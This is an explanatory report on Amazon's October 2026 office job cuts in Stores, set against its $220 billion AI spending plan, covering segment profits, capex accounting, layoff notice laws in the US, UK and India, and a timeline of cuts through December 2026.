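# Amazon's October 2026 corporate job cuts and its $220 billion spending plan

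## Amazon's businesses, its office workforce and the terms of its accounts

Amazon is a Seattle company that sells goods online and rents out computing power. In early October 2026 it cut fewer than 1,000 office jobs in the United States, India and the United Kingdom, according to Reuters' *Amazon Makes Fresh Job Cuts, Mainly in Retail Division* (2026). Free Press Journal's *Amazon Cuts Nearly 1,000 Jobs In India, US, UK* (2026) also reports the cuts, and adds that Amazon was planning to spend about $220 billion during the year, mostly on equipment for artificial intelligence (AI), and that its recruiters had been approaching former employees, including people it had laid off, about AI and cloud jobs. Amazon may be cutting office jobs to pay for the equipment, because AI now does some of the work, or for reasons that have little to do with AI.

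Andy Jassy, the chief executive, gave investors the $220 billion figure in July, as D'Innocenzio reported in *Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period* (2026). The recruiters' emails date from August, and the job cuts came in October.

Jassy ran Amazon's cloud computing business before he took over the whole company in mid-2021. CRN's *Amazon Layoffs* puts corporate layoffs during his tenure at 57,000 up to January 2026. Jeff Bezos founded Amazon and is now its executive chairman. Beth Galetti heads human resources as Senior Vice President of People Experience and Technology. She began her career as a software developer, and in August 2026 she described her return to programming with AI tools in an article on Amazon's site, *I'm an Amazon SVP who hadn't coded in 25 years* (2026).

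### Three segments and one division

Amazon splits its published accounts into three segments, each with its own sales and profit. North America and International divide its consumer business by region. The third, Amazon Web Services (AWS), rents computing power, storage and AI models to other organisations worldwide.

On 29 October, Amazon (2026) published its results for July to September, the three months before the job cut. In the table, operating income is sales minus the costs of running the business, before tax, interest and gains or losses on investments. The percentages are calculated from the dollar figures.

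| Segment, third quarter of 2026 | Sales | Share of sales | Operating income | Share of operating income | Operating income per $100 of sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | $112.9 billion | 56% | $8.7 billion | 31% | about $8 |
| International | $43.1 billion | 21% | $1.6 billion | 6% | about $4 |
| AWS | $46.0 billion | 23% | $17.8 billion | 63% | about $39 |
| Whole company | $201.9 billion | 100% | $28.1 billion | 100% | about $14 |

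AWS brings in less than a quarter of Amazon's sales but nearly two thirds of its operating income. Its sales rose 39.3% from a year earlier, the fastest rate in nearly five years, compared with 6% in North America and 5% in International. AWS's operating income rose 55%, according to Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026).

Results for a single quarter can be misleading, though, because shopping is seasonal. In the accounts that Amazon (2026) published in February, AWS earned 57% of operating income over the whole of 2025 but only half in the last quarter ($12.5 billion of $25.0 billion), because the holidays lift the retail business. The timing of Prime Day, Amazon's big summer sale, also held down retail growth in the third quarter of 2026. The sale fell in the third quarter in 2025 but moved to the second in most large countries in 2026. Amazon estimates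 that without that move, total sales would have grown about four percentage points faster than the 12% it reported.

Most of the October job cuts fell on Stores, a division that does not appear in the table. Stores runs Amazon's online shops, including the main website, as Sinkewicz notes in *Amazon to cut nearly 1,000 white-collar jobs across stores division* (2026). It also handles customer service, support for the outside businesses that sell through Amazon, and the engineering behind the shops. GeekWire's *Amazon confirms job cuts impacting hundreds of employees in retail unit* (2026) lists all three among the teams that lost staff.

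Stores is a division with its own executives and staff, whereas a segment is a category Amazon uses in its accounts. When Jassy presented the results for the end of 2025, he described Stores as "growing briskly across North America and International", which places its sales in both regional segments. Because the three segments add up to the whole company, the regional two also include every other business that Amazon does not book under AWS. Advertising is the main example, with sales of $19.64 billion in the quarter, according to Xinhua, or about an eighth of the two regional segments' combined sales.

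This makes it hard to judge the job cut by the profitability of the division that bore it. Amazon publishes no operating income for Stores alone. The nearest substitute is the combined result of the two regional segments, which earned $10.3 billion on sales of $156 billion, a margin of between 6% and 7%. That is much lower than AWS's margin, and it gives managers of the retail business a constant reason to control costs, with or without AI. But some of the $10.3 billion comes from advertising, and some of the costs belong to young businesses such as Zoox, which develops self-driving taxis, so the figure for Stores could be much higher or lower.

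Amazon's operating income rose from $17.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $28.1 billion a year later, and its operating margin, 13.9% of sales, was the highest in its history, so the company as a whole was not in trouble. Headlines nevertheless described the results as disappointing and profit as falling. Sales were below analysts' expectations, and the shares lost more than 5% in after-hours trading. The profit that fell was net income, which is counted after tax and includes investment gains. It slipped from $21.2 billion to $20.7 billion because the year-earlier figure included a pre-tax gain of $9.5 billion on Amazon's stake in Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models. Such a gain has nothing to do with how well the shops or the data centres run, so operating income is the better guide here. For the last quarter of 2026, which included the job cuts, Amazon forecast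 operating income of $28.5 billion to $33.5 billion, again well up on the year before.

### How large the office workforce is

Amazon's corporate employees are its office workers, such as engineers, managers, recruiters and support specialists. News reports often call them white-collar workers, and they are a minority of the workforce. Reuters' *Amazon axes 16,000 jobs as it pushes AI* (January 2026) reported 1.58 million employees in total, most of them in fulfilment centres, the warehouses where staff pick and pack orders.

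The usual figure for corporate employees is 350,000, a little over a fifth of that total. Daily Sabah's *Amazon earnings beat estimates on surging cloud growth* used it in October 2025, when Amazon announced 14,000 job cuts, and AFP's *Amazon to cut 16,000 jobs worldwide* (2026) attributed it to media reports from that same month. The figure describes the workforce before the two large rounds of cuts, in October 2025 and January 2026, that together removed about 30,000 jobs, although Chain Store Age was still using it when the second round came. Subtracting 30,000 would give 320,000, but only if Amazon had hired no office staff in the meantime, and it was recruiting for AI and cloud jobs.

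The uncertainty about the size of Amazon's office workforce makes little difference to the share affected by the October 2026 cut. The upper limit Reuters reported, 1,000 jobs, is about 0.3% of 350,000 office employees. The share would be 0.33% if the office workforce were 300,000 and 0.25% if it were 400,000. Among all 1.58 million employees, the cut is about six in every 10,000. The share within Stores must be higher, since most of the cut fell there, but Amazon does not publish a count of that division's office staff.

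The earlier 30,000 job cuts amounted to 8.6% of Amazon's 350,000 corporate employees, which AFP rounded up to "nearly" 10% and Chain Store Age to "close to" 10%. They amounted to less than 2% of the company's total headcount. The choice of base affects how deep the cuts look, and the corporate workforce is the fairer one because warehouse and delivery staff were never at risk in these rounds.

Seasonal hiring also makes total headcount a poor guide to office jobs. In October 2026, Amazon said it would hire 300,000 seasonal workers in the United States for the holidays, up from 250,000 the year before. That increase of 50,000 exceeds the number of corporate jobs Amazon cut in the two large rounds and the October one combined, so total headcount could rise even as office jobs fell.

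### When a server costs money and when a salary does

Job cuts and data centres involve two kinds of cost that accountants treat differently. Capital spending (also called capital expenditure, or capex) is money a company puts into things it will use for years, such as data centres, chips and robots. An operating expense is a running cost, such as a salary or an electricity bill, which the company deducts from profit in the period when it arises.

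When a company buys a long-lived asset, it spreads the price over the years it expects to use the asset, rather than charging it all against profit at once. Each year's share is called depreciation. This way, a machine that helps to earn money for five years counts as a cost in all five.

Suppose, ignoring tax, that Amazon spends $100 on a server and $100 on salary for one year's work, and pays for both in the first year. It expects to keep the server for five years, after which it will be worth nothing, and spreads the server's price evenly over that time.

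| | Year 1 | Each of years 2 to 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary: cash paid | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Salary: charge against profit | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Server: cash paid | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Server: charge against profit | $20 | $20 | $100 |

A $100 salary and a $100 server each use $100 of cash in the first year. The salary lowers that year's profit by $100, but the server lowers it by only $20. The server's other $80 lowers profit in four later instalments, with no further cash spent.

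This spreading does not affect free cash flow, which is the cash a company's operations bring in minus its net purchases of property and equipment ("net" because Amazon deducts what it receives from equipment sales and incentives). The salary lowers the cash from operations and the server adds to purchases, so either one reduces free cash flow by $100 in the first year. In 2025, Amazon's operations brought in $139.5 billion and its free cash flow was $11.2 billion. The difference of about $128 billion was that year's capital spending.

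Most jobs last longer than a year, so suppose that Amazon keeps the employee and also buys a new $100 server every January. The salary costs $100 a year in cash and reduces profit by $100 a year. The servers also cost $100 a year in cash, but their depreciation reduces profit by $20 in the first year, then by $40, $60 and $80, and by $100 only in the fifth, when Amazon is depreciating five servers at once. From then on, the two costs look the same in the accounts. If Amazon buys more servers each year than it did the year before, depreciation stays below cash spending for as long as the growth lasts.

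Amazon is in that last position. Its capital spending was $128 billion in 2025, and its plan for 2026 rose from $200 billion in February to $220 billion by July. Much of what it has paid for equipment has not yet been deducted from its profit, so it could report its highest operating margin ever for the third quarter while its free cash flow over the preceding twelve months was an outflow of $42.4 billion.

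Cutting back can also bring severance and impairment charges. Severance, the money a company pays people who lose their jobs, is an operating expense, so a job cut lowers profit before it raises it. Estimated severance costs reduced Amazon's operating income by $730 million in the last quarter of 2025. If Amazon scrapped the $100 server after three years, it would already have charged $60 of the price to its accounts and would have to charge the remaining $40 at once as an impairment, though no cash would leave the company that day. Amazon's accounts for the same quarter include $610 million of impairments, mainly on physical shops; in late January it announced that it was closing its remaining Fresh grocery stores and Go markets.

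A job cut also offsets more server spending in the profit figures than in cash. Ignoring severance, cutting a job that costs $100 a year saves $100 in cash in the first year, enough to buy one server. In the profit figures, the same $100 offsets a year's depreciation on five servers, which cost $500 in total to buy. Job cuts therefore help a company much more if it is concerned about its reported profit than if it is short of cash.

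## The October 2026 job cut and how it was carried out

Business Insider was first to report Amazon's October job cut, which the company had not announced. Some of the people losing their jobs contacted Reuters and shared posts from Amazon's internal channels on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Amazon then confirmed on Wednesday 7 October that it had cut what it called a small number of jobs, primarily in Stores.

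That Wednesday was also the last day of Prime Big Deal Days, Amazon's autumn sale for Prime subscribers, which ran on 6 and 7 October, according to KIRO 7's *Amazon layoffs hit hundreds in retail; Seattle impact unclear* (2026). Business Insider's first report was out by 8 October, because Reuters was crediting it with the story by then. A later Seattle Times article, carried by The Daily Chronicle as *More Amazon layoffs in Washington state, as 95 workers are cut* (2026), dates Business Insider's report to 9 October, which is too late to be the date of the first one.

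The spokesperson said in one sentence that Amazon had "adjusted parts of our Stores business" because "this structure will better enable us to deliver on our priorities", without naming any priority, savings target or technology. Amazon's spokesperson repeated the words about structure and priorities when the company cut hundreds more corporate jobs on 1 December, as KIRO 7's *Amazon lays off hundreds of corporate employees* (2026) shows, so the explanation is weak evidence about the cause of either round.

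Early reports said the cut affected teams in customer service, support for outside sellers and retail engineering. Reuters took its examples from the Slack posts, so its list may be incomplete. In November, Amazon linked a filing in Washington State to the same cut. The Daily Chronicle lists software engineers, product managers, other support staff and managers at several warehouses among the jobs in that filing.

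Reuters described employees in the United States, India and the United Kingdom as "among" those who lost their jobs, so employees in other countries may have lost theirs too. Amazon has not published a breakdown by country. The mention of India in Indian newspapers' headlines is not evidence that the country bore an especially large share of the cuts.

### Where "nearly 1,000" comes from

Amazon did not say how many jobs it cut. Reuters reported that the number was fewer than 1,000, citing one unnamed person familiar with the matter. That figure is only an upper limit, so Reuters' report does not support the claim that Amazon cut "nearly 1,000" jobs, which would put the number just below that limit.

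Within a day, "fewer than 1,000" had become "nearly 1,000" or "1,000" in some headlines. On 8 October, Fox Business used "nearly 1,000" in the headline of Sinkewicz's article, although the article's summary says "fewer than 1,000". Free Press Journal also used "nearly 1,000" in its text and attributed the figure to Reuters. Hindustan Times' *Amazon layoffs hit India again as company cuts 1,000 jobs globally* (2026) and The News International's *Amazon announces 1,000 corporate job cuts, primarily targeting retail division* (2026) dropped the qualifier from their headlines. The latter also attributes to Amazon an announcement it never made.

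Three weeks later, at the end of October, Amazon cut up to 250 jobs in its devices division. Reporters covering that cut mentioned the earlier round in passing, using the rounded number. Kanchwala, in *Amazon Lays Off About 250 Employees In Devices & Services Unit*, put it at "about 1,000" jobs. Prokerala's *Amazon lays off nearly 250 employees from devices and services division* (2026) repeated "nearly 1,000" without citing a source. Both articles placed all of those jobs in retail, although Amazon had said they were "primarily" there.

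| Source | Date | Figure in the headline | Figure in the text or summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters | 8 October | none | fewer than 1,000 |
| Sinkewicz | 8 October | nearly 1,000 | fewer than 1,000 |
| Free Press Journal | 8 October | nearly 1,000 | nearly 1,000 |
| Hindustan Times | 8 October | 1,000 | less than 1,000 |
| The News International | 8 October | 1,000 | fewer than 1,000 |
| Kanchwala | late October | none for the retail cut | about 1,000 |
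| Prokerala | 29 October | none for the retail cut | nearly 1,000 |

GeekWire and KIRO 7 wrote "hundreds" in their headlines, and the evidence doesn't support a more precise figure. If the true number were 400, "nearly 1,000" would be about two and a half times too large.

### The Washington State filing

The only location-specific count is for Washington, Amazon's home state. On 2 November Amazon submitted a Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) notice, which US law requires employers to give workers and the state before a large layoff. The notice covers 95 jobs and became public on the evening of 3 November, according to Bishop (2026), in *Filing*. Amazon told reporters that these jobs were part of the retail cuts already in the news, not a new round.

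Seattle offices account for 67 of the 95 jobs. The rest are in the Seattle suburbs of Bellevue and Redmond, in Sumner and Pasco, and among remote staff. The Daily Chronicle describes 15 remote employees as "additional", which would bring the total to 110 if taken literally. KIRO 7 describes the 95 as including remote workers, which would leave 13 jobs across the four cities outside Seattle.

The 95 Washington jobs give a rough estimate of the size of the whole round. State filings from January 2026 list nearly 2,200 Washington jobs among the 16,000 that Amazon cut that month, or about 14%. If Washington's share was the same in October, Amazon cut about 690 jobs worldwide. The share could easily have been different, since the October cut fell mostly on one division and included customer service staff abroad. The estimate is consistent with "hundreds" but doesn't particularly support "nearly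 1,000".

KIRO 7 reports that the jobs end between 7 December 2026 and 25 January 2027 and that, according to the notice, employees received at least 90 days' warning. That is hard to reconcile with the date Amazon confirmed the cut, 7 October, which is only 61 days before the first jobs end. If the notice is correct, Amazon must have told the employees whose jobs end on 7 December by 8 September.

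| Job ends | Latest day for 90 days' notice | Latest day for 60 days' notice |
|---|---|---|
| 7 December 2026 | 8 September 2026 | 8 October 2026 |
| 5 January 2027 | 7 October 2026 | 6 November 2026 |
| 25 January 2027 | 27 October 2026 | 26 November 2026 |

If the statement about 90 days is accurate, Amazon had notified the first departing employees by 8 September, a month before the cut became news. Anyone notified on 7 October would stay on the payroll until at least 5 January. The filing would then cover people notified on several dates, even though Amazon describes them all as part of one round.

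Alternatively, the 90 days may not have applied to everyone. A person who heard on 7 October and left on 7 December would have had 61 days' notice, just above the legal minimum of 60. That match is suspicious but could be chance, and an employer's written statement to a state agency deserves more weight. The leaving dates also span seven weeks, which suggests several notification dates. If everyone had been notified on the same day with equal notice, they would all have had the same leaving date.

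Fewer than 95 people may end up leaving Amazon, because the notice also counts the old jobs of employees who find another role at the company before their leaving date.

### When American law requires notice

The federal WARN Act of 1988 requires employers with at least 100 employees, not counting part-time workers, to give 60 days' written notice before a plant closing or mass layoff. The notice goes to the workers or their union, the state and the local government.

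A mass layoff is defined as a single site losing, within 30 days, either at least 500 employees or at least 50 employees who make up at least a third of its staff. A plant closing is the shutdown of a site, or of a distinct operating unit within one, that eliminates 50 or more jobs. Part-time employees don't count in either case.

On these figures, the October round looks too small to trigger the federal mass-layoff rule. Amazon employs tens of thousands of people in Seattle, so the 67 jobs cut there are far below the threshold of 500 jobs or a third of the staff. Counting each building as a separate site would make little difference, because a single building would still have to lose at least 50 people and a third of its workforce. The federal rule on closings could still apply if Amazon shut a whole unit.

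Washington state has had a stricter law, the Securing Timely Notification and Benefits for Laid-Off Employees Act, since 27 July 2025. It also requires 60 days' notice, and it covers employers with 50 or more employees in the state. It defines a mass layoff as 50 or more job losses within 30 days, even if they make up less than a third of the staff or are spread across several sites. The act also restricts when employers can include people on paid family or medical leave in a mass layoff.

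An earlier Amazon notice shows how much this difference matters. On 31 August the company disclosed 121 job cuts across 12 Washington offices and other facilities, according to KIRO 7's *Amazon laying off 121 Washington employees in Seattle, Bellevue, and Sumner* (2026). *Amazon lays off 121 workers across corporate and fulfillment jobs in Washington* (Schlosser, 2026) reported that the largest group at any one building was 49, in Bellevue. That is one short of the federal minimum of 50, and the cuts would also have had to make up at least a third of the building's staff. Washington's law counts cuts across the state, and 121 is more than twice its minimum.

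An employer cannot always avoid giving the notice required by the federal WARN Act by splitting a large layoff into small ones. If several groups laid off at one site within 90 days each fall below the act's threshold but together exceed it, they count as one layoff unless the employer proves that the groups had separate and distinct causes and that it was not trying to evade the law. US Department of Labor regulations require employers to look 90 days ahead and 90 days back when checking whether layoffs reach the threshold.

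Suppose an office has 120 employees and loses 30 in October and 25 in December. Neither cut reaches the threshold of 50, but together they total 55, or 46% of the staff. Both groups are therefore entitled to 60 days' notice unless the employer can prove that the cuts had separate causes. An office with 20,000 employees could lose 55 without triggering the rule, because its threshold would be 500.

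Amazon confirmed the Stores cut on 7 October, cut devices jobs at the end of the month and cut more corporate jobs on 1 December, all within 55 days. The law counts the dates on which jobs end, not the dates on which cuts are announced, but if the notice periods were similar, the jobs could also end within 90 days of one another. Whether the cuts count together would depend on which sites the workers came from and why Amazon chose them. The spokesperson gave nearly identical explanations in October and December, which would not help Amazon if it had to prove that the cuts had separate causes.

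Counting departures together may also explain why Amazon submitted the November filing only 35 days before the first job was due to end, although a notice to the state must normally arrive 60 days ahead. If only a few people were leaving in early December, their departures might not have required a notice by themselves, and Amazon may have included them when it reported the larger group. This explanation is inferred from the dates, and it would fit the earlier inference that Amazon had been notifying people in batches since September.

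An employer that breaks the federal act can owe each worker up to 60 days of back pay and benefits. A company that already keeps workers on the payroll for 90 days after telling them about the cuts faces little risk of that penalty. So for Amazon, the thresholds mainly determine what becomes public, because a round of cuts that stays below them leaves no official record of how many jobs were cut or where.

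### Consultation in the United Kingdom

British law requires employers to consult on large job cuts before making them, as well as to give notice. Under the Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992, an employer that proposes 20 or more redundancies at one establishment within 90 days must consult union or elected staff representatives. Consultation must begin at least 30 days before the first dismissal takes effect for 20 to 99 redundancies, and at least 45 days before for 100 or more.

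The employer has to discuss ways to avoid the dismissals, reduce their number and soften their effects, and try to reach agreement. It cannot lawfully treat the outcome as settled on the first day. If Amazon planned at least 20 redundancies at a British office and began consultation on 7 October, the earliest dismissals would have been on 6 November, or on 21 November if it planned 100 or more. The spokesperson's statement that Amazon had already "adjusted" its business would have been premature for those employees.

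An employer making fewer than 20 redundancies has no duty to consult collectively. It must still follow a fair procedure, which normally includes talking to each person individually, but the law sets no minimum period for those talks. Amazon cut hundreds of jobs worldwide, so the number in Britain could easily have been below 20.

Whether redundancies reach the threshold can depend on what counts as one establishment. This is usually the local unit to which an employee is assigned, as the European Court of Justice confirmed in 2015 in a case about the collapsed retailer Woolworths. Engineers in Edinburgh would therefore normally be counted separately from colleagues in London. The Employment Rights Act 2025 also allows for a threshold based on redundancies across a whole organisation, and the government scheduled this for 2027.

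Small rounds can stay below the British threshold more easily than the American one. Suppose a London office loses 15 people in October and another 15 in December. If the employer was already proposing both cuts in October, it was proposing 30 redundancies within 90 days and had to consult collectively. If the December cut was a new proposal, the count starts again, because the 1992 act leaves out employees about whom consultation has already begun. Whether the employer had to consult collectively therefore depends on what managers were planning in October, which outsiders can rarely find out.

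An employment tribunal can award each affected employee up to 180 days' pay if the employer fails to consult. The maximum was 90 days until April 2026. An employer planning 20 or more redundancies must also notify the government on form HR1, and failing to do so is a criminal offence. The government does not publish individual companies' forms, so Britain has no public notice like Washington's that would show Amazon's numbers.

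### Which Indian office staff the law protects

India's Industrial Relations Code, which came into force on 21 November 2025, gives its main protections to "workers", defined as people employed to do manual, unskilled, skilled, technical, operational, clerical or supervisory work. The definition excludes people in mainly managerial or administrative jobs, and supervisors who earn more than 18,000 rupees a month, which is well below normal pay for a corporate supervisor.

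A customer service agent who handles queries would probably qualify, as would a software engineer who manages nobody, but a team manager would not. The engineer's salary would not matter because the pay limit applies only to supervisors. Courts applying the older law, which had a similar definition, looked at a person's main duties and gave little weight to the job title. That matters at a technology company, where an employee with "manager" in the title may manage a product rather than people.

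The code calls dismissal for business reasons "retrenchment." A worker with at least a year's continuous service is entitled to one month's written notice with reasons, or a month's wages instead. The employer must notify the government and pay the worker 15 days' average pay for each completed year of service. It must also pay 15 days' wages for each retrenched worker into a reskilling fund, which passes the money to the worker.

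Factories, mines and plantations with 300 or more workers need the government's permission before they retrench anyone. The previous law set the threshold at 100. The rule does not cover offices, whatever their size, so Amazon did not need approval to cut corporate jobs in Bengaluru or Hyderabad. Dividing a layoff into small rounds does not change office workers' rights to notice and compensation, because those rights do not depend on how many others lose their jobs.

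Under one provision relevant to Amazon's approaches to former employees, an employer that hires within a year of retrenching workers must give those who are Indian citizens an opportunity to apply and prefer them over other candidates. The preference concerns the kind of work they did before, so inviting them to apply for a different job in AI would not necessarily satisfy it.

Managers outside the definition of a worker depend mostly on their contracts, and in some states on separate laws for shops and offices.

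### What the people affected receive

The legal minimum varies widely between the three countries, for example for an employee aged 35 with four full years of service, no managerial duties and no special contract terms.

| Country | Minimum notice | Minimum payment on leaving |
|---|---|---|
| United States (federal law) | 60 days if the layoff reaches a WARN threshold, otherwise none | none |
| United Kingdom | four weeks | four weeks' pay, counting at most £751 a week, so up to £3,004 |
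| India | one month, or a month's wages | 60 days' average pay, plus 15 days' wages through the reskilling fund |

British workers need at least two years' service to qualify for statutory redundancy pay, which rises to a week and a half's pay for each year worked from the age of 41. Some American states require more than the federal minimum. New Jersey, for example, requires large employers to give 90 days' notice of a mass layoff and to pay a week's severance for each year of service.

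Amazon gives US employees whose jobs it cuts more than federal law requires. In a message to staff about the January 2026 round, Amazon (2026) offered most US employees 90 days to look for another job inside the company, with different timing in other countries. Those who found nothing, or chose not to look, would receive severance pay, help finding work elsewhere and health insurance benefits where applicable. The message contained no formula for the severance.

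Those were January's terms, and Amazon has not published its terms for October. The Washington filing mentions 90 days' notice, which suggests that Amazon kept the same basic arrangement in that state. If so, an employee told on 7 October would be paid into January 2027, whether or not there was still work to do, and Amazon would save none of that employee's salary in 2026, the year of the $220 billion spending plan.

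Companies commonly make severance conditional on a promise not to sue. In a group layoff, US law gives employees aged 40 or over at least 45 days to consider such an agreement and seven days to withdraw after signing. For the agreement to waive age discrimination claims, the employer must also disclose the job titles and ages of those it selected and those it kept within the group under review. An employee can therefore learn more about how the company chose people than the public can from a WARN notice.

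Foreign staff on work visas have less time. The H-1B, the main US visa for skilled workers, depends on a job with a sponsoring employer, and Amazon is one of its largest users. When the job ends, the holder has up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, apply for another immigration status or leave the country. The period is shorter if their authorised stay ends first. The same limit applies to several other work visas, including the L-1 for people transferred from a company's foreign offices.

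US Citizenship and Immigration Services typically starts the 60-day grace period on the day after the last day for which the employer pays wages. Paid notice therefore gives a visa holder more time, while severance does not. An H-1B holder who was told on 7 October and stayed on the payroll for 90 days would have until 6 March 2027, 150 days in all. If the same worker had been dismissed immediately and given the same amount of money as a lump sum, the deadline would have been 6 December.

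The new employer must file a petition before the 60 days end, and the worker can normally start the job once the agency has received it. For people in the Washington filing, the deadlines run from 5 February to 26 March 2027, depending on when their jobs end. A transfer inside Amazon avoids the deadline if it takes effect before the old job ends. However, Amazon may have to file a new or amended petition if the worker moves to a different city or a substantially different job.

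## The job cuts from October 2025 to December 2026

Amazon cut about 27,000 jobs in 2022 and 2023. Jassy announced 18,000 of the cuts in January 2023 and the other 9,000 that March. In the two years before October 2025, Amazon made smaller cuts in its books and devices businesses and at its podcast company, Wondery, as DW reported. AWS cut at least hundreds of jobs in July 2025, according to The Star's *Exclusive-Amazon's AWS cloud computing unit cuts at least hundreds of jobs* (2025). Amazon then made two far larger rounds of cuts, in October 2025 and January 2026. Its cuts since then have been small again, including the one in Stores in October 2026.

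| Date | Jobs cut | Units | Countries | Origin of the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2025 | about 14,000 | human resources, operations, devices and AWS, among others | worldwide | Amazon |
| December 2025 | 84 | several businesses | US (Washington State) | state filing |
| 28 January 2026 | about 16,000 | AWS, Alexa, Prime Video, devices, advertising and delivery, among others | worldwide | Amazon |
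| 3 March 2026 | at least 100 | robotics | not stated | two unnamed people |
| May 2026 | "small number" | Selling Partner Services | not stated | Amazon gave no figure |
| May to early June 2026 | 57 | several businesses | US (Washington State) | state filing |
| 22 July 2026 | no figure | artificial general intelligence group | not stated | none |
| 31 August 2026 (date disclosed) | 121 | offices and warehouses | US (Washington State) | state filing |
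| 7 October 2026 | fewer than 1,000 | mainly Stores | US, India and UK, possibly others | one unnamed person |
| late October 2026 | about 250 | devices and services | not stated | press reports |
| 1 December 2026 | fewer than 1,000 | books, Kindle, Amazon Business and human resources | not stated | one unnamed person |

The 95 Washington jobs in the November 2026 filing have no row because Amazon described them as part of cuts it had already announced.

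### About 14,000 jobs in October 2025

Reuters reported before Amazon announced the October 2025 round that the company would cut about 30,000 jobs, or roughly a tenth of its corporate workforce, according to Fortune (2025). Amazon put the number at about 14,000 in a message to staff written by Galetti.

Galetti called the 14,000 an "overall reduction" in the corporate workforce, after "reducing in some areas and hiring in others". Read literally, this makes 14,000 a net figure. If Amazon cut 15,500 jobs and created 1,500, the overall reduction would be 14,000, but 15,500 people would have lost their jobs. Amazon did not give separate figures for cuts and hiring. News reports generally treat 14,000 as the number of people laid off, which is right only if the hiring was negligible.

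Galetti also told staff that Amazon expected to find "additional places we can remove layers" in 2026.

The 84 job cuts that Amazon disclosed in December 2025 were separate from the October 2025 layoffs. They were in Seattle and Bellevue, with leaving dates between 2 and 23 February 2026. Outlook Business' *Amazon is laying off 84 employees in Seattle and Bellevue* attributes them to decisions by individual businesses, and The Spokesman-Review also describes them as unrelated to the earlier layoffs.

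### About 16,000 jobs in January 2026

On 28 January 2026 Amazon announced about 16,000 more job cuts. Galetti said many teams had finalised their changes in October, while others had only just done so. The two rounds were therefore parts of one reorganisation.

The cuts probably surprised few employees, since Reuters had reported they were coming a week earlier. The American Bazaar reported that, the day before the announcement, some AWS employees received an email that used the plan's internal name, Project Dawn. The Stack seems to describe the same email, a premature invitation to a meeting about "impacted colleagues".

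Amazon did not disclose the full extent of this round of cuts. The units in the table come from employees' internal messages and online posts. Human Resources Director's *Amazon job cuts hit HR, books and Kindle units in latest layoffs* (2026), citing Reuters, adds retail and the artificial general intelligence group. Such lists depend on which employees wrote about the cuts, so they are a poor guide to how the 16,000 job cuts were divided among the units.

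The figures for Washington State are firmer. Amazon laid off 2,303 employees there in the October round and 2,198 in the January round, according to GeekWire, which puts the company's corporate jobs in the Seattle area at around 50,000. The 4,501 layoffs equal about 9% of those jobs, close to the 8.6% for the company as a whole. The comparison is rough because the layoffs cover the whole state and the 50,000 jobs only the Seattle area, but it suggests that Amazon cut jobs at headquarters at about the same rate as elsewhere.

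In October 2025 Amazon gave most affected employees 90 days to look for another job inside the company. For those whose 90 days began on 28 October, the period ended on 26 January 2026, two days before more cuts left thousands of other employees looking for internal jobs too.

### How the two rounds became "30,000"

The 30,000 in later reports is the sum of Amazon's two figures, 14,000 and 16,000. Reuters' sources had given the same number in October 2025, before Amazon had announced anything, which suggests that they knew of a plan covering both rounds. Nickelsburg (2026), in *Amazon lays off 16,000 employees in major reduction of force*, called January's cut "part two of a 30,000-person layoff". CIO Africa's *Amazon Cuts Off 16,000 More Corporate Jobs* notes that the total passed the 27,000 jobs cut in 2022 and 2023, making it the largest reduction in Amazon's history.

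Some reports are unclear about the sequence. In October 2026 Reuters wrote of "a larger round of 30,000 job cuts" that began in 2025 and continued into January, which a reader could easily take as a round on top of January's 16,000. *Amazon cuts jobs in robotics division amid cost reductions* (Vimal, 2026) described nearly 30,000 cuts as possible by mid-2026, although Amazon's announcements had already reached that number. The same article puts corporate job cuts since late 2022 at more than 57,000, which is 27,000 plus 30,000, with nothing specific added for the AWS, books, devices and Wondery cuts in between.

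### Smaller cuts from March to August 2026

The next known cut came five weeks after January's. On 3 March Amazon confirmed layoffs in its robotics unit, which designs machines mainly for the company's warehouses. Amazon didn't say how many jobs it cut, but two people told Reuters that at least 100 office jobs had gone, as The Star's *Amazon cuts more jobs; this time in robotics unit* (2026) reported. That figure is a minimum, unlike the "fewer than 1,000" of later rounds, so the actual number could be higher.

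In mid-May Amazon cut jobs in Selling Partner Services, which helps outside sellers set up on its site, ship goods and manage their accounts. A spokesperson told Vimal (2026) that the cut affected a "small number" of employees. The unit also appears in the Slack posts about October's Stores cut, so some of its staff went through two rounds of cuts in five months.

Amazon also made scattered cuts that became visible only when it reported their total in a state filing. In May and early June, it told 57 people in Washington that their jobs would end in August. They included 16 software engineers, along with product managers, marketing staff and some directors. Brad Glasser, an Amazon spokesperson, told GeekWire that "a few businesses" had made changes, in most cases affecting fewer than five employees each. For the total to reach 57, either at least 15 businesses made cuts, which is more than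 a few, or one or two of them cut many more than five people. Some of the 57 may have worked in Selling Partner Services, so the filing and the May announcement may partly cover the same people.

On 22 July Amazon cut jobs in the artificial general intelligence (AGI) group that develops its own large AI models, even though most of its capital spending that year was going into AI. AGI is a hypothetical AI system that would match or surpass human intelligence. A spokesperson said Amazon was "sharpening our focus on the initiatives that matter most for customers", according to The Star's *Amazon cuts jobs in its artificial general intelligence group* (2026). Amazon did not say how many jobs it cut. People Matters, citing CNBC, reports that people who customised models, or trained them further after their initial training, wrote on LinkedIn that they had lost their jobs.

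The 121 Washington job cuts that Amazon disclosed on 31 August included both office and warehouse jobs. Schlosser reported that the 49 affected employees at the Bellevue building with the most cuts ranged from entry-level software engineers to a vice president of legal. They also included applied scientists. Some of these scientists could have come from the AGI group, but that is a guess based on their job title.

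### The round of 1 December 2026

Amazon cut jobs again on 1 December, after the Stores cut of 7 October and the devices cut at the end of October. It confirmed the December round when Reuters asked. One person familiar with the matter told Reuters that the round affected fewer than 1,000 workers, in books, Kindle, human resources and Amazon Business, which sells supplies to companies and other organisations.

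GeekWire reported a few hundred job cuts in Stores and in People Experience and Technology, Amazon's name for its human resources organisation, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Confirms Corporate Job Cuts During AWS re:Invent* (2026). This is compatible with the other account, since a few hundred is fewer than 1,000 and the book and business sales teams could well belong to Stores.

*Amazon retail division sees job cuts, again* (James, 2026) reports that about 300 of the jobs were in Stores. That is 60% of the round if the total was 500, or less than a third if it was nearly 1,000. Amazon told KIRO 7 that most of the layoffs were in retail, e-commerce and human resources, but it would not give a total.

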